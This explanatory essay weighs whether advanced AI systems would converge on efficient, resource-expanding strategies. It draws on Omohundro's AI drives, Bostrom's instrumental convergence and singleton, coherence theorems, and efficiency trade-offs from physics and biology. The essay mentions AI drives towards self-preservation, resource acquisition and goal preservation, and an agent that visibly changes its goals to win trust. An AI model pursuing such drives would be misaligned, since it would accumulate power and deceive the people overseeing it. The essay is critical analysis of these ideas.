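# Whether Advanced AI Systems Would Converge on Efficient, Expansive Strategies

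## The argument and its terms

According to one argument, sufficiently capable AI systems would end up behaving alike, regardless of who built them or for what purpose. Their shared behaviour, on this argument, would be expansion, meaning that they would take control of ever more matter, energy and computing power. If the argument is sound, a forecaster could predict a good deal about a very intelligent machine without knowing its design or purpose.

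Suppose a shipping company in Rotterdam builds an AI system to route freight, and a public laboratory in Nairobi builds one to search for antibiotics. The teams have never met and share no code or data. Nobody would expect the two systems to do the same things today. Would they start to if both became far more intelligent than any person?

The variety of possible machines is a reason to doubt convergence. According to *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, two AI designs might resemble each other less than a human resembles a petunia. Humans share a brain architecture, but nothing comparable unites everything called AI. Real systems may turn out less varied than that. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) argues that computing costs and earlier design choices will confine developers to a tiny part of the possible range, so the first superintelligence will probably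 be a recognisable descendant of Claude or ChatGPT. But similarities inherited from common ancestors would not show how intelligence affects behaviour, which is why the example needs makers with no connection to each other.

The case for expecting likeness anyway has four premises:

1. Intelligence brings efficiency, and the processes that shape AI systems favour it for that reason.
2. Competition, training or self-improvement will push advanced AI close to the limit of efficiency.
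3. Near that limit, little room remains for differences in behaviour.
4. The behaviour that remains is expansive.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, the machines would be very efficient, but they might be efficient at very different things. The argument needs premise 3 to show that efficient machines would also be similar. Biology offers a partial model. Sharks and dolphins have much the same shape, though one is a fish and the other a mammal, because moving most other shapes through water at speed takes more energy. But jellyfish and flounders live in the same sea, survive in other ways, and look nothing like sharks.

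Premise 4 is a further step, since two machines could also converge on staying small. A machine can use resources efficiently without acquiring more, just as an efficient kettle does not need a larger share of the electricity supply. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), a lecture by an AI researcher who was then building self-improving software, presents using resources more efficiently and acquiring more of them as two separate tendencies.

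Critics reply that a system's behaviour depends on its goals as well as its capability, and that "efficient" does not describe a single outcome. Both objections depend on how one uses a few words.

### The terms

*Intelligence* is the most ambiguous of these terms. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay of April 2026, instead treats intelligence as fitness across niches: it helps an animal in any way of life, unlike a claw, which helps in only one. Fitness is whatever selection favours, so under the essay's definition premise 1, that selection favours intelligence, is nearly true by definition and carries no information. Under Bostrom's definition, the premise is a claim about the world, and it is false wherever planning uses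 more resources than it gains.

*Efficiency* is how much of a stated result a system gets from a given amount of resources. A kettle that boils a litre of water on 0.10 kilowatt-hours is more efficient than one that needs 0.13, but the order may change if the result is speed, or years of service per kilogram of steel. Bostrom makes a related point about technology in general, arguing that its costs and benefits must be judged against some particular agent's values. Mechanised looms raised the economic efficiency of textile production, but the handloom weavers who fought them may still have had good reasons to. A "limit of efficiency" is therefore the most of some stated result that the laws of physics allow from a given stock of resources, and it depends on which result is stated.

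An agent wants a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps with something else. For someone who plays the piano alone for pleasure, playing is a final goal. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which most people do because failing to would cause trouble that gets in the way of nearly everything else they want. When the agent is a machine, "wants" means that the system ranks possible outcomes and picks actions that it predicts will lead to the higher-ranked ones, which need not involve feelings.

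*Selection pressure* is anything that makes some variants of a system survive, spread or stay in use more often than others. A bookshop that sends back every title unsold after three months puts selection pressure on its stock. After a few years the books will suit the neighbourhood, even if the owner has read none of them.

An *expansive strategy* is a course of action that keeps bringing more matter, energy, space or computing power under an agent's control. A supermarket chain that puts each year's profit into new branches follows one. The acquiring must continue, so a family that buys a larger house and stays there for forty years is not following an expansive strategy. Omohundro's extreme example is a chess machine whose builders find that it seeks a spaceship, because most resources are in space.

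A *singleton* is a single decision-maker with no effective rivals. The term is Bostrom's, and in *What is a Singleton?* Bostrom (2005) says that a singleton must be able to block any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship could qualify, and so could a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent colonies were within reach. The concept matters to premise 2 because an agent without rivals is free of at least one of the pressures that are supposed to drive it towards the limit.

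### Similar means and shared ends

The claim that advanced AI systems would all behave alike can mean two things. *Convergence of means* occurs when agents with different final goals adopt similar methods. *Convergence of ends* occurs when agents that started with different final goals, or their successors, come to share the same final goals.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, serve a wide range of final goals. A standard illustration imagines one machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and another that wants as many diamonds as possible. *Instrumental convergence* points out that an observer who did not know which machine was at work could still guess that it would try to get more matter, energy and computation. The machines' final goals would remain different, so they would turn that matter into different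 things.

It is tempting to treat evidence for similar means as at least some evidence for shared ends. Usually it is very weak evidence, and a little probability theory shows why. Suppose an observer watches the freight system and the antibiotic system for a year and sees both buying processors and signing contracts for electricity. Call this behaviour B. How far B favours "they want the same thing" over "they want different things" depends on the ratio

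P(B | same ends) / P(B | different ends).

If instrumental convergence is true, B is likely whether or not the systems' ends match. The ratio is then close to 1, and the observer has learned almost nothing about those ends from a year of watching. So the stronger the case for convergence of means, the less an observer can infer about the systems' final ends from similar behaviour.

Better evidence would come from situations where growth conflicts with the original goal. For example, one could offer the antibiotic system ten times its computing power on condition that it gives up work on antibiotics for good. Accepting would suggest that the system has come to want computing power for its own sake, because a system that wanted it only as a means to finding drugs would have no reason to accept.

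Convergence on the same means might even keep agents' final goals different. Bostrom counts preserving one's final goals among the instrumental goals that most agents would share, because an agent whose goals changed would stop pursuing its current ones. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that visibly changes its goals to gain others' trust. But ordinarily, two systems that started with different goals would keep them even if they converged on all the same methods.

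Ends can still converge without any agent changing its own, if agents with other ends are replaced. For example, a street might have ten restaurants, each run by a cook devoted to a different cuisine. If rents rise, nine of them close, and pizzerias take over the premises, the street will serve little but pizza within a few years, even though no cook has switched to it. The phrase "or their successors" in the definition covers this kind of convergence. Arguments from instrumental reasoning don't address it, since they concern what a given agent would choose, not which agents will remain.

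Agents can have "the same ends" in two senses. They can agree about how the world should go, or each can want the same thing for itself. Bostrom notes that a singleton could form without conquest if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values and so acted, in effect, as one agency. That would require them to share ends in the first sense. Agents that each want *their own* growth share an end only as two runners who both want to win a race do, and they have as much reason to fight as the paperclip and diamond machines.

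### Three processes under one name

Premise 2 groups competition, training and self-improvement together, and *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* similarly groups training, selection, self-modification and competition. All of these can produce selection pressure in the broad sense of the definition, but they preserve different traits. For example, suppose one variant of the freight system spends 5 per cent of its time checking cargo for hazards, and an otherwise identical variant skips the checks.

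The first term is *competition between copies*, which can make careless systems more common without anyone deciding against safety. The variant without checks handles 100 loads for every 95 that the careful one handles. If customers run new copies in proportion to the loads handled, the ratio of careless to careful copies grows by a factor of 100/95 in each round. It doubles about every fourteen rounds, and from an equal start it reaches roughly 170 to 1 after a hundred. This requires only that copies differ, that their differences pass to the next copy, and that one variant has a steady advantage, which here depends on the luck that no unchecked cargo explodes.

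*Training by developers* can reverse the outcome. Developers adjust a system's internal settings over many rounds to raise a score they choose, then decide which version to release. If the score gives heavy weight to catching hazards, the careful variant wins despite being slower. But developers who are losing customers to a faster rival may change the score to reward speed, in which case market pressure shapes the system through them.

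When *a system redesigns itself*, it uses its current final goal to choose the next version. A freight system whose goal is to deliver goods without hurting anyone would keep its safety checks, while one whose goal is only to move tonnage would drop them. Because the choice depends on the goal the system already has, redesign is on its face the least likely of the three to change that goal.

Unlike competition, redesign can also correct flaws before they cause problems. Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and attacked it for hours every day for a month. Its ancestors had never encountered bumpers, so evolution had not removed the flaw. He argues that a self-improving system would search for such weaknesses in itself before encountering situations that exposed them.

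*The convergent dynamic we missed* similarly distinguishes internal optimisation, which serves a system's explicit goals, from external selection, which favours whatever meets the implicit needs of the system's components. Training doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it acts on the system from outside, as competition does, but people steer it toward a purpose. Anyone who relies on "selection" in an argument therefore has to specify which process they mean. A singleton, for instance, might end competition between copies and still keep redesigning itself indefinitely.

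### Where the argument comes from

The four premises are reconstructed from a line of work that began outside AI; no single author set them out in this form. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled waves of interstellar settlers. In his model, competition at the frontier eventually determines how the leading colonists behave, provided that colonies vary in their values and are free to act on them. Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the paper behind the lecture, predicted that self-improvement would give machines tendencies towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) extended his prediction to sufficiently advanced systems "of any design". Omohundro left final goals for the designers to choose, so in his version only the means converge. In blog posts of the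 2010s, the British philosopher Nick Land extended the convergence to final goals. He wrote that the drives on Omohundro's list "exhaust the domain of real purposes", in a passage that the blogger Malcolm Pollack reproduces in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017). The April 2026 essay credits Land and recasts his position as a claim about which agents would prevail under selection, while conceding that a brilliant machine devoted to paperclips is possible.

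## Why intelligence is thought to bring efficiency

The link between intelligence and efficiency in premise 1 can be either a definition or a prediction about machines. Several well-known definitions of intelligence already include efficiency, though they differ in which results and resources they compare. Adopting such a definition does not change how much a machine wastes. The prediction rests mostly on an argument Omohundro gave in 2007, which has since drawn detailed objections.

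### Three definitions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation here means steering events towards outcomes that rank high in one's own preferences. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes to measure it by taking all the possible outcomes and finding the fraction that the agent likes at least as much as the one it got. The smaller the fraction, the more optimisation, which he expresses in bits:

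bits = log₂(1 / fraction).

An outcome that only one in a thousand would match is worth about 10 bits, and each further bit halves the fraction. "Cross-domain" excludes specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human who watches a beaver can work out how to build a dam too (an illustration quoted in Keenan 2008).

Yudkowsky first suggested measuring efficiency by dividing bits of optimization by the resources used. Hanson replied that this made little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) Yudkowsky conceded that the method was naive. He imagines one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion calculations, but the second is far more impressive, because blind guessing, at one calculation per guess, would reach about 40 bits in a trillion guesses but need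 roughly a trillion trillion to reach 80. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have to settle for a partial ranking, in which the more intelligent of two systems is the one that does better with the same resources.

A reader of the same essay raised a different objection, that bits measure how small a target is, not how hard it is to hit. Only two strings of ten million binary digits alternate perfectly, so producing one scores 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can do it.

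In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from that experience. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a series of puzzle tests for AI, still uses this definition. Efficiency here means gaining more skill at unfamiliar tasks from less prior knowledge and practice. Chollet counts both because developers with unlimited training data can produce skill in a system that generalises badly. If two programs play a new card game equally well, one after ten hands and the other after ten million, the first is the more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word.

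Omohundro's account is closer to economics. An intelligent system has limited physical resources, and it uses them in the way it expects to produce the most of whatever it values.

A system can be efficient in one of these ways without being efficient in the others. The program that learned the card game in ten hands might use as much electricity as a small town and be no less intelligent by Chollet's definition. Of the three accounts, only Omohundro's deals directly with matter and energy, the resources an expansive system would accumulate.

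### The argument from waste

Omohundro took his model of a rational agent from economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described an ideal decision-maker that has since become standard in economics textbooks. It has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it, and a separate set of probabilities, which represent its beliefs. For each available action *a*, it adds up the utilities of the possible outcomes *o*, weighted by their probabilities:

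EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

It then takes the action with the highest total, or *expected utility*. Suppose the freight system values an on-time delivery at 10 and a late one at 0. If lorries arrive on time 80 per cent of the time and trains 90 per cent, the lorry has an expected utility of 8 and the train 9, so the system sends the goods by train.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this way of deciding from axioms. Omohundro saw that as a weak basis for predicting machines, since a program with a complicated history need not obey such axioms. He argued instead that disobeying them wastes resources. Everything a system does, whether computing or building, uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). He defined a *vulnerability* as anything that uses up these resources with no benefit from the system's own point of view.

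Inconsistent preferences are one source of vulnerabilities. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers being in San Francisco to being in Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Suppose the three trips cost $6, $4 and $8 in fuel, and each preference is strong enough to justify the cost. After one loop, the driver has spent $18 and is back in Palo Alto with the same reason to leave. A driver who starts with $180 makes ten loops and ends up in Palo Alto with no money. Without the preference for Palo Alto over Berkeley, the driver would have stopped in Berkeley after spending $10.

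Inconsistent beliefs can waste resources too. Suppose a gambler thinks that each of the two horses in a race has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The gambler will pay $6 for a ticket on either horse that returns $10 if that horse wins. A bookmaker who sells the gambler both tickets takes $12 and pays out $10, whichever horse wins.

Omohundro claimed to have proved that a system with no vulnerabilities of these kinds must behave as a rational economic agent. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove each vulnerability it finds, because it can use the resources it saves to pursue its goals. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to converge on the same small class of agents, whether they started as neural networks, theorem-provers or products of artificial evolution.

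Evolution doesn't reliably go this far, because many flaws, like the one in Omohundro's bird, do no harm until circumstances change. He notes that the irrationalities researchers have recorded in humans tend to appear in situations that were rare while human minds were evolving. A self-improving system could look ahead, for instance by working out how it would respond to an offer nobody had made yet.

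But looking ahead also uses resources. Suppose a flaw would waste 100 units of energy and has a one in a thousand chance of mattering. The expected loss is 0.1 units, so if finding the flaw takes 5 units of energy, an efficient system should not look for it. By the argument's own standard, a system should stop improving itself before it is perfectly consistent.

Omohundro's argument also requires that the system want to improve itself. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to do so would have reason to fear more capable systems, which makes self-improvement less likely than most people assume. This objection applies more strongly to an AI building a much more powerful successor than to one making small corrections to its preferences, which is all Omohundro's argument needs.

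### How a rational agent divides its resources

Omohundro expects a rational agent to have an *efficiency drive*, a tendency to get more out of the same resources while doing the same tasks. He calls these tendencies drives because a system's goals can override them, though the system loses something by doing so. In software, this drive would lead to better algorithms and tighter data compression. In hardware, it would favour reversible computation, which in principle need not generate heat.

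The *resource balance principle* describes how an efficient system would divide resources among its parts. Omohundro's example is the human body, which has limited room for the heart and lungs. If a slightly larger heart would help the body more than slightly smaller lungs would harm it, the heart should get some of the lungs' space. At the best division, a little extra space would help the body equally whichever organ got it.

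To put numbers on this, suppose a system has 100 units of hardware to divide between processing (*x*) and memory (*y*), and its utility is

3 ln x + 1 ln y.

Each extra unit adds less than the one before, because the natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly. One more unit of processing adds about 3/x, and one more unit of memory adds about 1/y. With 50 units of each, these gains are 0.06 and 0.02, so moving a unit from memory to processing adds about 0.04. The system should keep moving units until the two gains are equal, at 75 units of processing and 25 of memory, where both are 0.04. A system that kept the even split would need about 114 units to do as well as the 75/25 split does with 100.

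The principle also applies to memories. A system might store an encounter with a tiger in full because the details could save its life, while compressing less important memories and forgetting events that will never recur.

Now suppose the first system routes freight, and the system searching for antibiotics needs memory more than processing, so that its utility is 1 ln x + 3 ln y. It should choose 25 units of processing and 75 of memory. The two systems follow the same rule but arrive at opposite allocations. In Omohundro's argument, systems converge on a way of deciding and allocating. His abstract describes this as convergence to an architecture and a universal principle of allocation, neither of which fixes the utility function. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the same separation. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but treats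 this as an assumption about how they pursue their goals, which is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

It can also be hard to tell from outside whether a system is efficient. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gives the example of a mind that would rather have two units of processing than one of memory. The unit of memory may be worth less to the mind than the two units of processing, or the mind may use memory badly. An observer who doesn't know the mind's goals can't easily tell which.

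### Does avoiding waste require expected utility?

Omohundro's theorem is the most disputed step. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the results that AI researchers cite for the claim that agents must maximise expected utility or suffer avoidable losses. He found that none of them establishes it. What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved is that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

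- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third option.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

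The theorem does not mention losses. Further arguments, with their own assumptions, are needed to show that violating an axiom causes losses. Thornley finds that Omohundro's version overlooks the continuity and completeness axioms, and omitting completeness is the more damaging mistake.

Completeness can fail in ordinary cases. Someone might prefer neither a Fabergé egg to a long-lost wedding album nor the album to the egg. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If the dollar makes no difference, they have a *preferential gap*. No utility function can represent this gap, because equal utilities would imply that the extra dollar creates a preference, and unequal utilities would imply that the person already had one.

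Thornley describes a simple policy that protects a person with such a gap from exploitation, which is never to accept an option worse than one they have already turned down. Without it, they might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. With it, they refuse the second trade and keep the album, because they have already given up the egg and the dollar. Refusing goes against none of their preferences, since they did not prefer the egg to the album. Thornley proves that the policy works generally for agents that have transitive strict preferences, know in advance which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits Petersen with a more formal version of the argument.

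The driver's circular preferences are still a fault, because Thornley's proof assumes the agent has none. But an agent can avoid waste without a utility function, so Omohundro's class of surviving agents is too small.

The best reply is that the agent may not meet the condition of knowing which trades are coming. Suppose the freight system cares about both speed and safety but has no exchange rate between them. In the morning it uses an hour on a check that catches 2 hazards. In the afternoon it unexpectedly gets a chance to catch 10 hazards in an hour, and it declines. It has caught 2 hazards in an hour when it could have caught 10 in the same time. Thornley's policy does not prevent this, because the option the system turned down in the morning was to do no check, and it does not prefer that to the result it got. A fixed exchange rate of, for example, 5 hazards per hour would have prevented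 it, because the system would have skipped the first check and done the second.

Thornley would attribute the loss to ignorance, not to the preferences. But Omohundro's argument is about wasted resources, and the hour is wasted whatever the cause. Real systems seldom know all their future choices, so a system that often faces a trade-off has a reason to settle on a rate for it. It has much less reason to do so for things it hardly ever trades. The reply also doesn't determine which rate to choose, because any fixed rate would avoid this kind of waste.

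The philosopher Adam Bales raised a different objection, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* endorses: behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can have large drawbacks and only limited benefits. Exploitable preferences do harm only if someone finds and exploits them, and a swindler usually has easier methods, such as lying. Companies survive in competitive markets even though their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no director has them. Repairing such preferences also has drawbacks. If the driver's successor came to prefer Berkeley to Palo Alto, it would pay for a trip that the original driver would regard as a move to somewhere worse.

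Omohundro's version of the argument partly answers this. His driver loses money just by driving, without any swindler. When ordinary conditions expose an inconsistency, it wastes resources, and a system has reason to remove it. Bales himself suggests a weaker claim, that advanced systems will come closer to consistency in situations they are likely to meet, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. This claim is easier to defend than Omohundro's theorem, and it fits the point that searching for rare flaws may use more resources than it saves.

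Even if an agent's preferences were fully consistent, an observer would learn little from that about its goals. The driver might enjoy arriving somewhere new, in which case the fuel isn't wasted. With enough freedom in choosing the utility function, one can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* likewise concludes that one can infer little from expected utility theory alone about what goals advanced AI would have.

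Language models provide some evidence on the weaker claim, although their developers trained them and they did not repair themselves. *Utility Engineering* (2025) calls preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used a similar approach to measure how often 20 models made cyclical choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. On a dataset from Quora, cyclical choices were rarer in more capable models (correlation −0.67). Some models strongly favoured options in a particular position. Without them the correlation was −0.60, and on a second dataset, of professional tasks, it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models.

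A model whose preferences rarely run in circles may still lack a single stable ranking. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave models transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000, but found that they broke the rule that adding a third option should not affect the choice between the first two. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether models' inconsistencies were random slips around one ranking. If a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent, and its slips are of the usual random kind, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Every model tested broke this condition too often for a single ranking to explain the results.

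Completeness is harder to test. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the data used to align AI systems force people to pick one option, with no way to report that two are incomparable. Tests that force a model to choose have the same weakness. To find a preferential gap, a researcher would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model's choices changed.

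### The frame problem

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that maximising a realistic utility function is physically impossible. One difficulty is writing the function down, since even someone buying an ordinary product cares about its price, safety, looks, durability and much else, and has no precise way to score or weigh them all.

The other difficulty is computing the best action. Heylighen cites the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. A chess game with about 30 possible moves per turn and about 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has far more possibilities than chess. A machine that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites damaging wood, and if it replaced the wood with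 metal, it would then have to consider rust.

Heylighen argues that animals cope because evolution has given them many separate values that direct their attention to what matters. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can act, and the crack of a twig can make fear override hunger. He regards the frequent conflicts between these values as an advantage because they let an animal change course when circumstances change. He thinks language models absorb a similar mixture of values from human writing. He argues that forcing such a system to serve a single utility function would remove the filters that make it intelligent, and concludes that the usual scenarios of instrumental convergence also fail.

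The best reply is that a system doesn't need to compute the exact maximum. Yudkowsky accepts that exact expected-utility maximisation is out of reach for most real problems and uses it as a standard for judging practical methods. Omohundro, in the 2008 paper, likewise expects systems only to *approximate* rational economic behaviour. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without examining anything like 10⁸⁸ sequences, and it had a single goal that its makers could write down exactly. An efficient system would use rules of thumb, because the resource balance principle applies to thinking too. It should stop searching when the likely gain from more search no longer justifies the resources used. So the frame problem rules out perfect maximisation, but a system can still pursue one goal very effectively. Heylighen's point about writing the function down remains strong for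 a goal such as human welfare but is much weaker for counting paperclips.

However, the reply gives up something that premise 3 depends on. Two perfect maximisers with the same goal, beliefs and options would make the same choices, apart from ties, but two systems that rely on rules of thumb may not, because their rules depend on the problems they have met. A freight system that learned from seaports could use different shortcuts from one that learned from railways, and neither could search all the possibilities to find out which shortcuts were better.

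## Why efficiency is not a single target

Efficiency is a ratio of results to resources, so it can't be calculated until someone specifies which results and which resources count. Premise 3, that systems near the limit of efficiency have little room left to differ, would be plausible if all systems approached the same limit, but the limit depends on those choices.

Changing either the result or the resource being measured can reverse an efficiency ranking. A bus that burns 30 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres with ten passengers uses 3 litres per passenger, while a car carrying only its driver uses 6. The bus is twice as efficient at moving passengers, but if the result is simply a vehicle driven 100 kilometres, the car is five times as efficient. Similarly, suppose two solar panels are the same size, but one turns 25 per cent of sunlight into electricity and the other turns 20 per cent at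 half the price. The cheaper panel gives more electricity per dollar but less per square metre, so it would suit a farmer with a spare field, while the other would suit the owner of a small roof.

The problem arises even in natural selection, where success is measured in offspring, because biologists still have to decide how to count them. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, found that the usual measures of fitness in microbes give different results, which can change what an experimenter concludes. For example, one mutant might gain 6 per cent on its rival in a day of six generations, and another 8 per cent in a day of ten. The second mutant has the larger advantage per day but the smaller one per generation.

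### Pareto frontiers

Most machines have to do several things well. Suppose the Rotterdam company's freight system can choose among four lorries for the same route:

| Lorry | Hours per trip | Energy per trip (kWh) | Breakdowns per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 900 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 400 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 700 | 1 |
| D | 9 | 750 | 3 |

Lorry D is worse than C in every column, so the system can reject D without knowing anything about the cargo. Economists say that C *Pareto-dominates* D, meaning it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Of the other three, A is the fastest, B uses the least energy and C breaks down least often, so none of them dominates another. The designs that no other design dominates make up the *Pareto frontier*.

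Choosing among A, B and C requires putting a value on an hour, a kilowatt-hour and a breakdown. If energy costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour and a breakdown costs $10,000, a trip carrying cut flowers, which lose $100 of value every hour, costs $640 with A, $850 with C and $930 with B. Gravel loses perhaps $10 an hour, which makes B cheapest at $210, against $220 for C and $280 for A. If the cargo is vaccines that also lose $10 an hour, but a breakdown ruins $100,000 worth of stock, C costs $310 and A and B each cost more than twice as much.

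Premise 3 is right about lorry D, because almost any pressure towards efficiency will remove designs that are worse in every respect. Better engineering will also move the whole frontier, giving faster lorries that use less energy and break down less. But it won't shrink the frontier to a point unless one design becomes best at everything. The frontier is typically a curve with two measures and a surface with three, so each additional measure tends to leave efficient systems more room to differ.

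### Power against efficiency

Some trade-offs come from physics and would remain however good the engineering became. One is the trade-off between power and efficiency in a simple electric circuit, where a 10-volt source drives a current through a load such as a heater. The source has an internal resistance of 1 ohm, which turns part of its energy into heat. The current is the voltage divided by the total resistance, and the power the load receives is the current squared times the load's resistance. A 1-ohm load draws 5 amps and receives 25 watts, but another 25 watts are lost inside the source, so the efficiency is 50 per cent. A 9-ohm load draws 1 amp and receives 9 watts, with only 1 watt lost inside the source, so the efficiency is 90 per cent.

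In general, if V is the voltage, r the internal resistance and η the share of the energy that reaches the load, the load receives

P = (V² / r) × η × (1 − η),

which for this source is 100 × η × (1 − η). Power peaks at 25 watts when efficiency is 50 per cent and falls to nothing as efficiency approaches 100 per cent. A load of one-ninth of an ohm also gets 9 watts, but at 10 per cent efficiency, so it uses nine times as much energy as the 9-ohm load to do the same work. Everything below 50 per cent is therefore like lorry D. Everything from 50 per cent upwards is on the Pareto frontier, because more power always means lower efficiency.

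Prices can pick out a point on that frontier. Let each unit of energy delivered to the load be worth p, and each unit drawn from the source cost c. The source supplies 100 × (1 − η) watts in all, so the profit is 100 × (1 − η) × (pη − c), which is highest at

η = ½ × (1 + c/p).

The best efficiency is 50 per cent if energy is free, but 90 per cent if each unit drawn costs 80 per cent of what a delivered unit is worth. Two owners who both optimise perfectly could therefore run the same source at different outputs, delivering 25 watts in the first case and 9 watts in the second.

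Heat engines have a similar trade-off between efficiency and power. An engine running between a hot side at temperature T₁ and a cold side at T₂ cannot exceed an efficiency of 1 − T₂/T₁, known as the Carnot limit, and it approaches that limit only by running so slowly that it delivers almost no power. *Efficiency of a Carnot engine at maximum power output* (1975) derives an efficiency at full power of 1 − √(T₂/T₁) for an engine whose power depends on how fast heat can flow in and out. At 1,200 and 300 kelvin, the Carnot limit is 75 per cent and the efficiency at full power is 50 per cent. The paper's formula also described existing engines well, which suggests that their builders had accepted much waste in exchange for power.

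In 1922 Alfred Lotka argued that natural selection favours the organisms that are best at capturing available energy. In 1955 the ecologist Howard Odum and R. C. Pinkerton built on this, arguing that living systems develop towards the efficiency that gives the most power, which lies somewhere in the middle of the range. According to *03 MppLab V1.09*, a computer model of their idea, one of their examples was Atwood's machine, in which a falling weight lifts a lighter one over a pulley. If the two weights are nearly equal, almost all the energy goes into lifting, but the lift is very slow. A tiny weight rises quickly but stores very little energy. For a lift that starts from rest, the average power is greatest when the lighter weight is about 62 per cent of the heavier. The efficiency that gives the most power varies from one device to another, and *Maximum Power And Maximum Entropy Production*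 notes that the best combination of load and working rate has to be found by experiment for each system.

If Odum and Pinkerton were right, selection would often push organisms *away* from the highest efficiency. The trade-off in the circuit is certain, but their claim that selection favours power has been neither refuted nor established. In *How the Second Law of Thermodynamics Has Informed Ecosystem Ecology* (2016), Chapman, Childers and Vallino, who are sympathetic to the claim, found only about a dozen studies that had explicitly tested it. None of those that cited the 1955 paper measured power as a function of efficiency, which was the paper's main idea. Ecologists also don't agree on how to derive the principle from more basic theory. Chapman and colleagues suggest that it may describe young ecosystems, where there is still room to grow, while mature ones use all the energy they can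 get on maintenance. In a webinar on energy and evolution, Hall and McWhirter list at least eight competing principles that researchers have proposed for what guides evolution, including maximum power, minimum entropy production (roughly, least waste) and, from 2024, maximum efficiency.

### Fast and wasteful, slow and thrifty

Cells provide firmer evidence. They carry energy in a molecule called ATP, which they make by breaking down food such as glucose. A chemical reaction runs forward only if it releases some energy, so the more of that energy the cell captures as ATP, the less remains to drive the reaction. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* explains that a reaction with the maximum ATP yield would have no energy left to drive it. Beyond some point, getting more ATP from each unit of food therefore slows ATP production.

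Baker's yeast can get energy from glucose by fermentation or respiration. According to *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior*, fermentation yields 2 molecules of ATP per molecule of glucose and respiration yields 32. Yet plentiful glucose suppresses respiration, even though it is the more efficient process by this measure.

Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, argued that whether a cell does better by using food quickly or efficiently depends on who gets the food it leaves behind. Suppose a fast cell takes up 20 molecules of glucose a second and makes 40 ATP, while a thrifty cell takes up 1 and makes 32. If each has a private store of 1,000 molecules, the thrifty cell ends up with 32,000 ATP and the fast one with 2,000. But if they share the store, the fast cell grows faster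 for as long as the glucose lasts, and it gets most of the glucose the thrifty cell saves.

In one model, Pfeiffer and colleagues gave an efficient strain ten times as much growth per unit of food as a wasteful strain, which they introduced later in a trace amount. They concluded that the faster, more wasteful type can still have the advantage when the two compete for a shared resource. Efficiency can evolve where cells live in separate patches, because the food a cell leaves is then likely to feed its relatives. *Competing metabolic strategies in a multilevel selection model* describes the situation as a social dilemma, in which individuals gain by being selfish unless everyone does the same.

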